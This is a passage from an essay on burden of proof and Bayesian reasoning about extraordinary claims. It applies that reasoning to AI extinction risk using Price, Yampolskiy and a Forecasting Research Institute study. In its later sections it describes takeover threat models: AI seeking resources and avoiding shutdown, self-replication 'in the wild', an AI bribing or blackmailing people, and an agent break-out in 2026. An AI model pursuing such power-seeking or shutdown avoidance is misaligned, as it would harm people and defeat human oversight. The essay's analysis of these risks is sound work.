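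Even among people who want only the truth, one side can have a greater duty to provide evidence, because requiring everyone to defend every claim would waste time. Someone who denies that dinosaurs are extinct should argue for it, but someone who mentions their extinction needn't. A sceptic about AI catastrophe may therefore be entitled to let the other side argue first. But if she believes that catastrophe is extremely unlikely, she needs evidence for that belief whether or not anyone asks to hear it.

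### What a precaution costs

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 1,000 units if a catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. The measure is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe times 1,000 is more than 1, which means a probability above 0.1%. The jury formula gives the same threshold. Taking the measure needlessly wastes 1 unit, failing to take it when needed loses 999 units more than taking it, and 1/(1 + 999) is 0.1%. If the measure costs 50 units instead, it is worth taking only if the probability is above 5%.

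In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.12% among sceptical participants and 20% among concerned ones.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss averted | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2 | Worth taking | Not worth taking |
| 20% | 200 | Worth taking | Worth taking |

Although one estimate is more than 160 times the other, both people should accept the cheap measure, and neither has to persuade the other about the risk first. But they have to argue about the risk before they can agree on the expensive measure, because its threshold lies between their estimates.

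The two people would no longer agree on the cheap measure if it worked only 80% of the time. For the sceptic, it would then avert an expected loss of 0.96 units, which is less than it costs. The example also assumes that both people value the loss equally. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent may value the loss at far more than 1,000 units, which would lower her thresholds.

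### Price's "big bang, low bar"

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and to concentrate on the risks that AI already poses. The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), replied that the editors had overlooked a basic principle of risk management. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.
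2. Human extinction would be far more disastrous than the failures that safety engineers usually deal with. The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 killed seven people, and extinction would kill eight billion.
3. Leading AI scientists warn that AI could cause extinction, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny.
4. Wrongly dismissing their warning would therefore cost much more than wrongly taking it seriously.
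5. When one error costs much more than the other, the side that risks the costlier error should bear the heavier burden of proof. This is why a prosecutor has a heavier burden than the defence.

Price concludes that setting the concern aside requires an exceptionally strong case, while taking it seriously requires very little justification.

The first premise restates the previous calculation in words and is hard to dispute as long as the precaution is cheap. The third relies on expert judgement, and Price accepts that major figures are on both sides. The fourth is the most open to objection, because the cost of taking a warning seriously depends on what people do about it. Funding research costs little, while halting an industry costs a great deal. Price's own request is modest. He wants a single community to work on both the present and the long-term risks of AI, and he objects to *Nature*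 dismissing one of them as "fearmongering".

His main example also involves a fairly minor precaution. The day before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster seals, warned that freezing weather made a launch too dangerous. The company at first recommended a delay, but its managers overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. The engineers only had to show that the risk was too great compared with the harm of a delay, not that the shuttle would probably explode. The principle works well here, but it would be harder to apply to a permanent ban on a technology that might also save lives.

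Price derives a figure for acceptable risk from commercial aviation. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, and if about three a year have serious accidents, the rate is roughly one in 10 million. He offers this as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. The comparison is crude partly because it is unclear whether one flight corresponds to a single model, a year of development or the whole attempt to build superintelligence, and the total risk would be very different in each case.

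Price's argument shifts the burden on action but not the burden on belief. How bad extinction would be does not affect how likely it is, and Price says that he is not taking sides on whether the warnings are right. He does ask dismissive experts whether they have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken, which sounds like a demand about belief. But the claim that extinction is improbable enough to ignore needs much stronger support than the claim that it is improbable. A sceptic who estimates the risk at 0.12% may have excellent grounds for calling extinction improbable, but by Price's standard her estimate is 12,000 times too high to ignore.

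### Imagined disasters and the burden on restrictions

If the bar for action is low enough, any imaginable disaster seems to clear it. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people unless you give him your wallet. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough that the expected harm exceeds the value of your wallet. A NASA manager raised a milder version of the problem when he asked Thiokol whether he was supposed to wait until April to launch.

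Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm. He adds that the worry doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts claim are not tiny. This reply is good only if the experts have good reasons for their figures, since a claimed probability of 10% is otherwise as easy to produce as the mugger's threat. People who call for precautions therefore still have an epistemic burden, though a lighter one than their critics sometimes demand. They need to support the claim that the probability is above the threshold for the measure they want, and that threshold may be well below 1% for a measure that demands little.

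Hahn and Oaksford use slippery-slope arguments to show that the strength of an argument depends on both the probability and the severity of the outcome. "Banning private ownership of automatic weapons is the first step towards a communist state" is a weak argument because the outcome is so improbable, even for listeners who would hate it. "Legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger objection than "legalising cannabis will lead to more reggae", even if both effects are equally likely, because people care more about heroin use.

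Imagined disasters can also support opposite policies. One person may fear that a new AI system will design a deadly virus, while another fears that without the system nobody will find a cure for the next natural one. Both fears meet a very low standard of proof, which is a reason to examine them but not a basis for deciding whether to build the system. That decision requires an estimate of how likely and how bad each outcome is.

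A second objection is that restrictions are actions too. If there is a presumption against restrictions, as Whately's debater claimed, someone who wants a ban on AI can't point to the danger and wait for developers to prove her wrong. The objection is sound, since a ban has drawbacks, may fail, and may be hard to lift once an agency exists to enforce it.

Supporters of a ban can reply that continuing is also an action. Price notes that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is just one of the options. Neither side can then treat its position as a default that needs no justification. The size of each burden depends on the downsides of the proposed action and whether people can undo it. A three-month delay that a company can end at any time needs much less justification than a permanent worldwide ban. Releasing a model's weights, which nobody can recall afterwards, needs more justification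 than offering the same model through a website that its owner can shut down.

### Yampolskiy's burden on developers

Yampolskiy demands that developers show their AI is safe, as the makers of any other product must. Under this rule, critics don't have to show that it is dangerous. If the evidence about a system is inconclusive, the developer has not met the burden of proof and cannot release it.

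A rule that developers must prove an AI system is safe before releasing it places a burden on action, and it can be reasonable even if most AI systems are harmless. A regulator who refuses to approve an untested drug hasn't found that the drug is toxic. Likewise, a developer's failure to prove that a system is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous. The rule governs release, so it doesn't support critics who move from "nobody has shown that this is safe" to the belief that "this will probably kill us."

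Software also complicates the comparison with other products, because it is an exception to the practice Yampolskiy appeals to. He himself points out that users typically have to click "Agree" on terms in which the developer accepts no responsibility for whether the software works. Defenders of the rule can answer that AI should be treated more like medicine than like a word processor, but then they need a reason. The obvious one is that an unsafe AI system could do much more harm, which brings them back to an argument like Price's, in which the burden grows with the stakes.

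Elsewhere Yampolskiy does make claims about what people should believe. He compares some sceptics to those who deny climate change, and calls it "pure denialism" to deny that existing systems pose any risk. He is more cautious about superintelligence, and accepts that it is reasonable to call doubts about it scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He also argues that it is almost undeniable that somebody might build a dangerous AI on purpose. This argument meets an epistemic burden for the claim that AI *could* do serious harm, but it gives little support to any particular probability of extinction.

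His answer to people who expect a slow, manageable approach to superintelligence is closer to a presumption about how to act. He says that nobody knows how quickly an AI system might go from human-level ability to superintelligence, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. A reader can accept this without thinking the worst case is likely. How much preparation it justifies depends on what people would have to give up to prepare.

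### Arguing about priors instead

Some people in the debate over a pause in AI development would rather not talk about burdens. They suggest replacing "the burden of proof is on you" with "my prior is low, and here is why". For example, someone who puts the burden of proof on supporters of vaccination, because it is unusual to put something into one's body, is implicitly judging vaccines by a very broad group of substances. If he states this as a prior, others can ask why he chose that group. Likewise, one person may start by treating AI as just another new technology and another by treating it as something like an approaching asteroid. Once they say so, they can discuss which comparison is better.

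This is an improvement when "the burden is on you" is only used to end a conversation, but it doesn't replace the practical burden. The people with estimates of 0.12% and 20% should both accept the cheap measure, despite their disagreement about the probability. Two people who share a prior of 3% may still disagree about a measure because one expects it to cost 1 unit and the other expects 50. A "prior against a pause" mixes the two questions, because it could mean that the danger is improbable or that pauses usually do more harm than good.

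Discussing the disagreement in terms of priors also leaves out the duty to defend one's view when challenged. If Nora says her prior is high and Paul says his is low, they have reported their beliefs without giving each other a reason to change them. A norm that speakers must defend their priors when asked would solve this, but it is itself a burden of proof. Even if the directors agreed on a prior of 3%, they would still need a default course of action.

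## The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is probably the best-known rule about how much support a claim needs. Many writers call it the Sagan standard, after the American astronomer Carl Sagan. Homeland Security Newswire applied it to Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents. People who quote the rule seldom explain how much evidence would be enough, though a short calculation can give the amount, given a prior probability. It is harder to agree on which claims are extraordinary, because the word has several meanings and only one of them affects how much evidence a claim needs.

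### From Hume to Sagan

The rule grew out of eighteenth-century arguments about miracles. In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume started from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He argued that people trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something people have seldom observed, people's experience of witnesses conflicts with their experience of the world, and the report loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is.

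Hume defined a miracle as a violation of the laws of nature. He wrote that no testimony could establish one unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more likely that this had happened or that the witness was lying or mistaken.

Strange events can pass this test. Hume imagined that authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers brought back the same story from everywhere. He thought philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain and look for its cause. But if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, reappeared after a month in her grave and ruled for three more years, he would rather believe that she had faked her death.

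The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace quantified the idea in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, concluding that "the more extraordinary the event, the greater the need" for strong proofs. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that it was white. In ten million such draws, the white ball would come up about 10 times, and the witness would correctly report it 9 times. The other 9,999,990 draws would be black, and he would falsely report white in 999,999 of them. Only 9 of his 1,000,008 reports of a white ball would be true, although he is generally reliable.

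The modern wording comes from arguments about the paranormal. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi wrote in *On the Extraordinary* (1978) that "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof." Sagan used the familiar version in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain*. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, recounts that the book discussed levitation, visits by alien spacecraft and a belief that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids, and dates Sagan's television broadcast of the phrase to 14 December 1980. Sagan still supported investigating such things, writing that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued". His change from "proof" to "evidence" made the rule more usable, since scientists rarely prove anything with certainty, while evidence comes in degrees.

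### How much evidence is enough

*Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (2012) defends the slogan by restating it in terms of probabilities, each relative to some body of knowledge. As in the brake warning light example, the new odds, or posterior odds, equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor.

A claim with one chance in a million of being true has prior odds of 1 to 999,999, so it needs a Bayes factor of about a million to reach even odds. That might come from a single piece of evidence, or from six independent pieces with a factor of ten each, because the factors multiply.

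| Independent pieces of evidence, each worth ten | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 100 to 999,999 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999,999 | 1% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 to 999,999 | 50% |
| 8 | 100,000,000 to 999,999 | 99% |

The first four pieces together raise the probability by only about one percentage point, although each multiplies the odds by the same factor as the later ones. Someone who examines the eight pieces one at a time will find that none makes the claim believable on its own. If she discards each piece for that reason, she will reject a claim that the evidence as a whole makes 99% probable.

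Even odds are only a convenient threshold. A person who wants to be 99% sure needs evidence about a hundred times stronger than one who wants to be 50% sure. But for an ordinary claim with prior odds of 1 to 4, a single piece of evidence that is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false raises the probability from 20% to about 71%.

"Extraordinary evidence" therefore means evidence with a high Bayes factor, and it can be dull. Suppose a trainer says her dog can smell a disease that no dog has ever detected. In each trial, the dog chooses which of two samples comes from a patient. A dog without the ability would get 20 trials in a row right about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20). If a dog with the ability would always succeed, 20 correct choices have a Bayes factor of about a million. A video of the dog howling beside a man who later fell ill would be more dramatic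 but much weaker evidence, because dogs howl for many reasons and people keep the videos that turn out to be striking.

### Why a stranger's name is strong evidence

Very large Bayes factors are common in everyday life. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu recalls telling someone his name. He puts the prior odds of someone having that name at 1 to 1,000,000, and guesses that his listener would afterwards have bet at 20 to 1 that it was on his driving licence. If so, two spoken words had a Bayes factor of 20 million. His other examples include a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital and a person who says he can juggle.

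Eighteenth-century writers argued over a similar case, a lottery with 100,000 tickets described by the French mathematician Condorcet. If a trustworthy man says that number 256 won first prize, nobody doubts him, although the odds were 99,999 to 1 against that number. Some concluded that testimony keeps its full force however improbable the event. Others objected that we would then have to believe a sensible man who said a woman had given birth to twelve boys as readily as if he had said one.

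Both sides had noticed something true, and the calculation shows how the cases differ. In another of Laplace's examples, an urn contains a thousand numbers, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn. If it was, he had a 90% chance of announcing it. If it wasn't, he would have to lie and choose 79 from 999 false answers, which would happen about once in 10,000 draws. The Bayes factor is therefore about 9,000, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 9 to 1 that 79 was drawn, the same as the odds that the witness is telling the truth about anything else.

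A witness who wants to lie about a black ball in the other urn can only say "white", so his report of a white ball multiplies the odds by only 9, far too little to overcome odds of a million to one. A false report is much less likely to match a particular number or name. Someone who isn't called Mark Xu, for example, could give any of a huge number of other names.

This also explains when a name should arouse suspicion. One reader of Xu's essay would have doubted a stranger who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. The name may be no rarer than Xu's, but someone joking is much more likely to choose it. The reader borrowed a distinction from the philosopher William MacAskill, who separates merely unlikely claims from "fishy" ones, where the evidence has another explanation that is not wildly improbable. Laplace made the same point about printed letters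 on a table that spell "Constantinople". That order is no less likely by chance than any other, but a person could easily have arranged the letters that way.

Other readers thought Xu's example made certainty look too easy to reach. Marcello Herreshoff asked what would follow if one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence. No licence could then make anyone more than 99.9% sure of a stranger's name, because the thief's would look the same. A few words can make a one-in-a-million possibility likely, but making it nearly certain takes evidence that rules out the remaining explanations. Ronny Fernandez added that genuinely extraordinary claims usually start with probabilities far below one in a million.

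Testimony can also provide almost no evidence. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's essay, describes a man who answers "no" when someone asks whether he is evil. The parody gives this answer a factor of less than 2, because most evil people would also say "no". A reader pointed out in a comment on the parody that the same "no" is fairly strong evidence that the man speaks English.

### Witnesses who share a mistake

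Multiplying Bayes factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and supporting a very improbable claim usually requires multiplying many of them. Laplace calculated how likely two witnesses who agree are to be wrong. One number is drawn from an urn of a hundred, and both witnesses report that it was number 2. One witness tells the truth nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten. If they have not spoken to each other, the chance that the report is false is only 1 in 2,080, because two independent liars would rarely choose the same number. If the less reliable witness is repeating what the other told him, the chance is still 1 in 10.

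Reports also become less reliable as people pass them on. Laplace imagined a story passed through twenty people, each of whom has a 90% chance of repeating it correctly. The probability that it arrives intact is less than one in eight. A listener who counts the twenty people as twenty witnesses will have far too much confidence in a story that is probably wrong.

Experiments can share a weakness too. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the dog's handler knows which sample comes from the patient and gives it away by glancing at it. A dog that can't smell the disease would get all 20 trials right about once in a thousand experiments instead of once in a million. The Bayes factor falls from a million to about a thousand, and a claim that started with a probability of one in a million ends at about 0.1% instead of 50%. Twenty more trials would help a great deal with a handler who doesn't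 know which sample is the patient's, but would hardly help with the same handler, because his glances would explain those results as well.

Satvik Beri, a data scientist whose comments appear with Xu's essay, thought that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of information and ignore the connections between them, and underconfident when they round strong evidence down to more reasonable-looking odds. Both mistakes are more serious when a claim needs evidence that multiplies its odds by a million. Six pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten are enough if they are independent, but if all six rest on the same flawed measurement, together they may multiply the odds by little more than ten.

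### Four meanings of "extraordinary"

People may call a claim extraordinary because it is improbable given what is known, unprecedented, contrary to expert opinion, or momentous if true. Only improbability raises the amount of evidence needed to believe it, since a claim can have any of the other features and still be probable.

A claim made up of several plausible statements can need far more evidence than any of them would need alone. Laplace discusses two witnesses, one of whom reports seeing a man dead fifteen days ago, while the other reports seeing him alive yesterday. Each report is ordinary, but together they imply that a dead man came back to life, so at least one of the witnesses is almost certainly wrong.

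When a new bridge opens, no lorry has crossed it. The claim that one will cross safely is unprecedented but very probable, because engineers know how strong the steel is and have built similar bridges. The claim that a particular ticket will win next week's lottery has many precedents but is improbable.

A lack of precedent matters when it leaves people with no good reason to expect the event. Hume wrote of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The reports didn't contradict his experience, because he had never been anywhere cold. But nothing he had seen would lead him to expect water to turn solid suddenly at a certain temperature instead of thickening gradually as it cooled. Hume thought the prince was right to demand very strong testimony, even though the reports were true. A sensible prior can favor the wrong conclusion, so people need to revise it as reports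 come in.

Expert opinion matters to the extent that experts on the subject tend to be right. Suppose a group of engineers has been right about 999 of the last 1,000 bridges, and a group of political commentators about 6 of the last 10 elections. A claim that contradicts the engineers starts with about a one in a thousand chance of being true, while a claim that contradicts the commentators starts with about four in ten. Only the first needs unusually strong evidence. Someone who has already lowered her prior because the experts disagree with a claim shouldn't also ask for additional evidence because it is "against the consensus", since that would count the experts' opinion twice.

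When a claim is momentous, the stakes affect what people should do about it, but not how likely it is to be true. Suppose a fatal heart defect and a harmless quirk of colour vision are equally rare, and the tests for them are equally reliable. A doctor should follow up a positive test for the heart defect and may well ignore one for the colour vision quirk, but she has no reason to believe one result more than the other.

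A momentous claim can, however, give people a motive to deceive. Laplace considered an argument connected with Pascal, in which witnesses promise an infinity of happy lives to anyone who obeys a certain rule. Even a tiny chance that they are right seems to make obedience worthwhile. Laplace replied that lying witnesses would have every interest in promising as much as possible, so the size of the promise weakens their testimony. He compared them to a witness who would benefit from announcing that the highest number had been drawn from an urn. With a thousand numbers in the urn, if the witness lies one time in ten and half of his lies name the highest number, his announcement has less than a 2% chance of being true, compared with 90% for the same announcement from a witness with nothing to gain.

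Hume noticed a similar effect that doesn't involve fraud. People enjoy surprise and wonder, so they repeat astonishing stories more readily than dull ones. This is a reason to check who is speaking and what they gain. It isn't a reason to demand more evidence from everyone who makes an important claim, since a witness with nothing to gain from reporting the highest number is as believable about that number as about any other.

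### Deming's defence of novel findings

Deming accepts a version of the rule but argues that people misuse it against findings that are merely new. He blames Sagan for never defining "extraordinary", which let others apply the word to any idea the majority rejected.

One of his examples concerns the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began about 12,900 years ago. In 2007 a group of geologists suggested that a comet or asteroid striking North America had caused it. Sediment from that time contains tiny balls of glass and carbon, extra iridium, and burnt material consistent with widespread fires. Pinter and Ishman called the impact an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence, and warned that "spectacular stories" use up scientific credibility. Scientists still dispute the hypothesis, so the example doesn't show that Pinter and Ishman were wrong to doubt it. But the slogan does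 little to help resolve such a dispute. It is more useful to estimate how rare large impacts are, which gives the prior, and how often similar sediment forms without one, which is part of the Bayes factor.

Deming reserves "extraordinary" for claims that a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts. The claim that a piece of lead will hang in the air qualifies, because people have seen lead fall countless times. The claim that someone could build a heavier-than-air flying machine never qualified, because the stones people had seen fall had no wings or engines. Deming says that the claim of cold fusion, the production of heat from nuclear fusion near room temperature, would be extraordinary only if a very large number of trials with identical apparatus had failed.

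He is right about the flying machine, but his demand for identical trials is too strict. No two experiments are identical, so by his rule a thousand failures would not count against the same apparatus painted a different colour. Scientists use theory to decide which differences matter, such as wings on a flying machine, and which don't, such as the colour of a fusion apparatus. Theory can also give them reason to doubt that an untried experiment will succeed. Physicists had reason to doubt cold fusion before anyone counted failed trials, because atomic nuclei repel one another strongly and rarely get close enough to fuse at low temperatures.

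Deming attributes his definition of "extraordinary" to Hume, but it is closer to Hume's definition of a miracle. Hume called freezing "extraordinary" for someone from a hot country and said that such a person would need "pretty strong testimony" to believe in it, although it did not contradict their experience.

Deming also defines extraordinary evidence as an extraordinarily large number of observations. If people have seen lead fall a million times, he argues, they need a million and one observations of floating lead to establish the contrary. Hume invites this reading when he tells his readers to subtract the smaller number of observations from the larger. But observations differ greatly in strength. When Xu introduced himself, that single observation had a factor of 20 million. A million reports copied from one source are only slightly stronger evidence than a single report.

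Deming's complaint about unsurprising claims is better founded. He cites Ted and Ben Goertzel, who say that scientists don't require enough evidence for such claims. When a large group of researchers repeated published psychology experiments, only 47% of the original effect sizes fell within the range that the new results supported. Unsurprising claims need less evidence than surprising ones, but they still need some. People who apply the rule only to ideas they dislike will accept many false but familiar claims.

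### Is the prior a matter of taste?

The formula determines how far evidence should change a person's prior, but not what the prior should be. Truzzi defined the extraordinary as the unexpected and conceded that what people expect depends on their experience and background. Tressoldi, whom Deming also quotes, considers the rule central to the scientific method but admits that measures of extraordinary evidence are "completely reliant on subjective evaluation". If people may choose any prior, they can reject an unwelcome claim by choosing a low enough one.

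Defenders can reply that some priors have much better support than others. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007), from a blog on science and scepticism, bases the rule on centuries of accumulated scientific knowledge and on differences in the quality of evidence. Someone who gives levitation a tiny prior can point to everything physicists know about gravity. This reply works well for levitation, but less well for claims on which scientists have little relevant knowledge.

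Strong evidence can also lead people with different priors to similar conclusions. Suppose one person starts at odds of 1 to 99 and another at 1 to 999,999. After evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 million, the first is almost certain and the second is 99% sure. If the evidence multiplies the odds by only 100, the first reaches about 50% and the second about 0.01%, so they still disagree sharply about whether to take the claim seriously. The dog's trainer can run more trials until both are satisfied. Nobody can run repeated trials of an event that would happen only once, such as an AI catastrophe, so disagreements about it depend much more on how people choose their priors.

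A critic who assigns a claim a low prior still has to justify it. In 1987 Truzzi complained that many self-described sceptics were denying claims about the paranormal rather than doubting them, and had gained a "false advantage" by using the name. Someone who only doubts a claim has no burden of proof, but someone who says it has one chance in a million should be able to explain what she knows that makes it so improbable. Otherwise, she has given others no reason to require a Bayes factor of a million.

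## Which claim about AI is the extraordinary one

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Both sides accepted the Sagan standard. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out humanity, while the concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that people could go on living alongside something smarter than themselves.

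### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how the institute chose the participants. The eleven sceptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, and two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

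For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had started to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well, since each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did.

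The participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might narrow their disagreement. They and the organisers came up with about 250. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude that leading systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The answer would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

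The median sceptic said that such a finding would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Her odds would go from 1:999 to 1:99, a Bayes factor of about ten. She gave the finding a 1% chance. If one person held all these views, she would expect the finding in about 10% of the futures that end in catastrophe and about 1% of those that don't. Three independent findings of that strength would be more than enough to raise her estimate from 0.12% to 20%.

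The deadline for the question is 31 December 2030. An incident such as the break-out of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would not by itself be enough for a "yes", which requires an evaluator to conclude that AI systems have all three abilities. If the answer is "no", the concerned group's median would drop from 25% to about 23%. Both groups think a "yes" unlikely, so most of the convergence Rosenberg and colleagues expect from this question would come from that drop.

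Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change.

### How far apart the groups are

An estimate of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, so the concerned group's odds are about 208 times the sceptics'. That is a large disagreement between people who have spent weeks on the same arguments, but 208 is small by the standards of the Sagan rule. The median sceptic would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 832 to reach even odds, while in Mark Xu's example a stranger saying his name had a factor of 20 million. She considers catastrophe improbable, but far less improbable than levitation. However, strong evidence about a future catastrophe is much harder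 to get than strong evidence about a name.

The median member of the concerned group gave humanity an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and even the most worried member gave 45%. If "extraordinary" means improbable, nobody in the study could call survival to 2100 extraordinary. The concerned participants could still reasonably say that survival needs an explanation, and that sceptics had not given them a good enough one.

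Rosenberg and colleagues present the disagreement over the word "extraordinary" as an observation about how participants reasoned, and they don't report asking anyone to rate the two claims. Their medians also need careful interpretation because estimates varied widely within each group. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned group's from 2.4% to 55%. The highest sceptical estimate and the lowest concerned one therefore imply nearly the same odds, while the odds at the two extremes differ by a factor of more than a million. Using the groups' averages instead of their medians reduces the factor of 208 to about 68.

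One person may not be able to hold all of a group's median estimates consistently. The concerned group's median was 25% before anyone knew what METR would find, 25% if METR found the dangerous abilities, and about 23% if it didn't. Anyone who would lower their estimate if METR didn't find the abilities would have to raise it if METR did. The organisers also chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how divided experts or the public are.

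The size of the gap also depends heavily on the claim. When the organisers asked about less extreme outcomes and longer periods, the groups' odds were much closer.

| Claim | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
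| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| AI causes at least one of the same outcomes within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

The "very bad outcomes" were extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Most sceptics evidently didn't find it extraordinary that AI might do terrible harm, but they doubted that it would do so this soon and this completely. Several thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk "a high risk".

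### Two claims that can both be improbable

A person can consistently find both "AI will kill everyone" and "people will survive alongside smarter-than-human AI" improbable, even though they sound like opposites. The first is a prediction about what will happen, while the second is about what will happen if somebody builds such an AI, and perhaps nobody ever will.

Suppose a woman gives smarter-than-human AI a 5% chance of arriving this century, and thinks it would kill everyone nine times out of ten.

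| Outcome by 2100 | Her probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 95% |
| Somebody builds it and everyone dies | 4.5% |
| Somebody builds it and people survive | 0.5% |

She agrees with the sceptics that AI is unlikely to kill everyone. She also agrees with the concerned group that people would be unlikely to survive if such an AI existed, and puts their chance in that case at only one in ten. Anyone who wanted to convince her of either claim would need good evidence.

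The medians in the study are hard to reconcile with this position. The sceptics gave "powerful AI" a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. If all the danger comes from powerful AI, dividing each group's median for catastrophe by its median for powerful AI puts the chance of catastrophe once powerful AI has arrived at about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. These figures may not match any participant's view, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. But they suggest that the groups disagree mainly about what powerful AI would lead to.

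Part of that disagreement may still be about how capable the AI would be. The organisers defined powerful AI as a system that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Some sceptics expected the remaining few per cent to include important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought machines would be slow to acquire physical skills. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

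A sceptic can therefore expect powerful AI this century, expect people to survive it, and have no view on whether they could survive a true superintelligence. She might not believe the claim the concerned group finds extraordinary.

### A dangerous conclusion from ordinary premises

Some of the concerned participants denied that their own view was extraordinary in the first place. One of them, under the alias Wesley, thought the case for danger was easy to understand and not at all convoluted. It had three premises:

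1. People are trying to build something so powerful that it could kill everyone if it wanted to.
2. They seem to be making progress.
3. They don't currently know how to control what it would want.

Sceptics disputed the first premise, arguing that killing everyone is very hard because people live in so many remote places. Some thought it would take advances in robotics that are unlikely by 2100. A concerned participant replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do much of the damage through computer systems.

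The second premise was less controversial, given the 90% and 88% figures, though some sceptics thought superintelligence would require new ideas as well as larger models.

The dispute about the third premise was largely about the word "currently". Sceptics expected testing, research and regulation to improve before AI became dangerous enough to cause extinction. Concerned participants answered that many capable people had already worked on controlling AI with little success, and that companies have strong incentives to hurry.

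Even if all three premises are true, extinction follows only if the AI also wants something that leads it to kill everyone and people fail to stop it. Sceptics said that an AI could have an enormous range of goals, few of which require getting rid of humanity. Concerned participants said that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On that view, an AI might kill people because they were in the way, or as a side effect of using up what they live on.

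Counting possible goals can't settle which claim is extraordinary, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. How training shapes those goals matters much more. One sceptic argued that systems trained on human data would develop human values. A concerned participant replied that a system can copy human behaviour in familiar situations without sharing the internal processes behind it, and may then behave very differently in new situations. Sceptics also noted that nobody had yet shown extreme power-seeking in practice, and that violence and deception have drawbacks for whoever uses them.

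Wesley's argument is a good answer to anyone who puts AI catastrophe in the same category as razor blades staying sharp inside pyramids. A sensible person might believe each premise on ordinary evidence. But a sceptic can accept all three and still give the two missing steps a low probability, so the argument is little help in choosing between 0.12% and 20%.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

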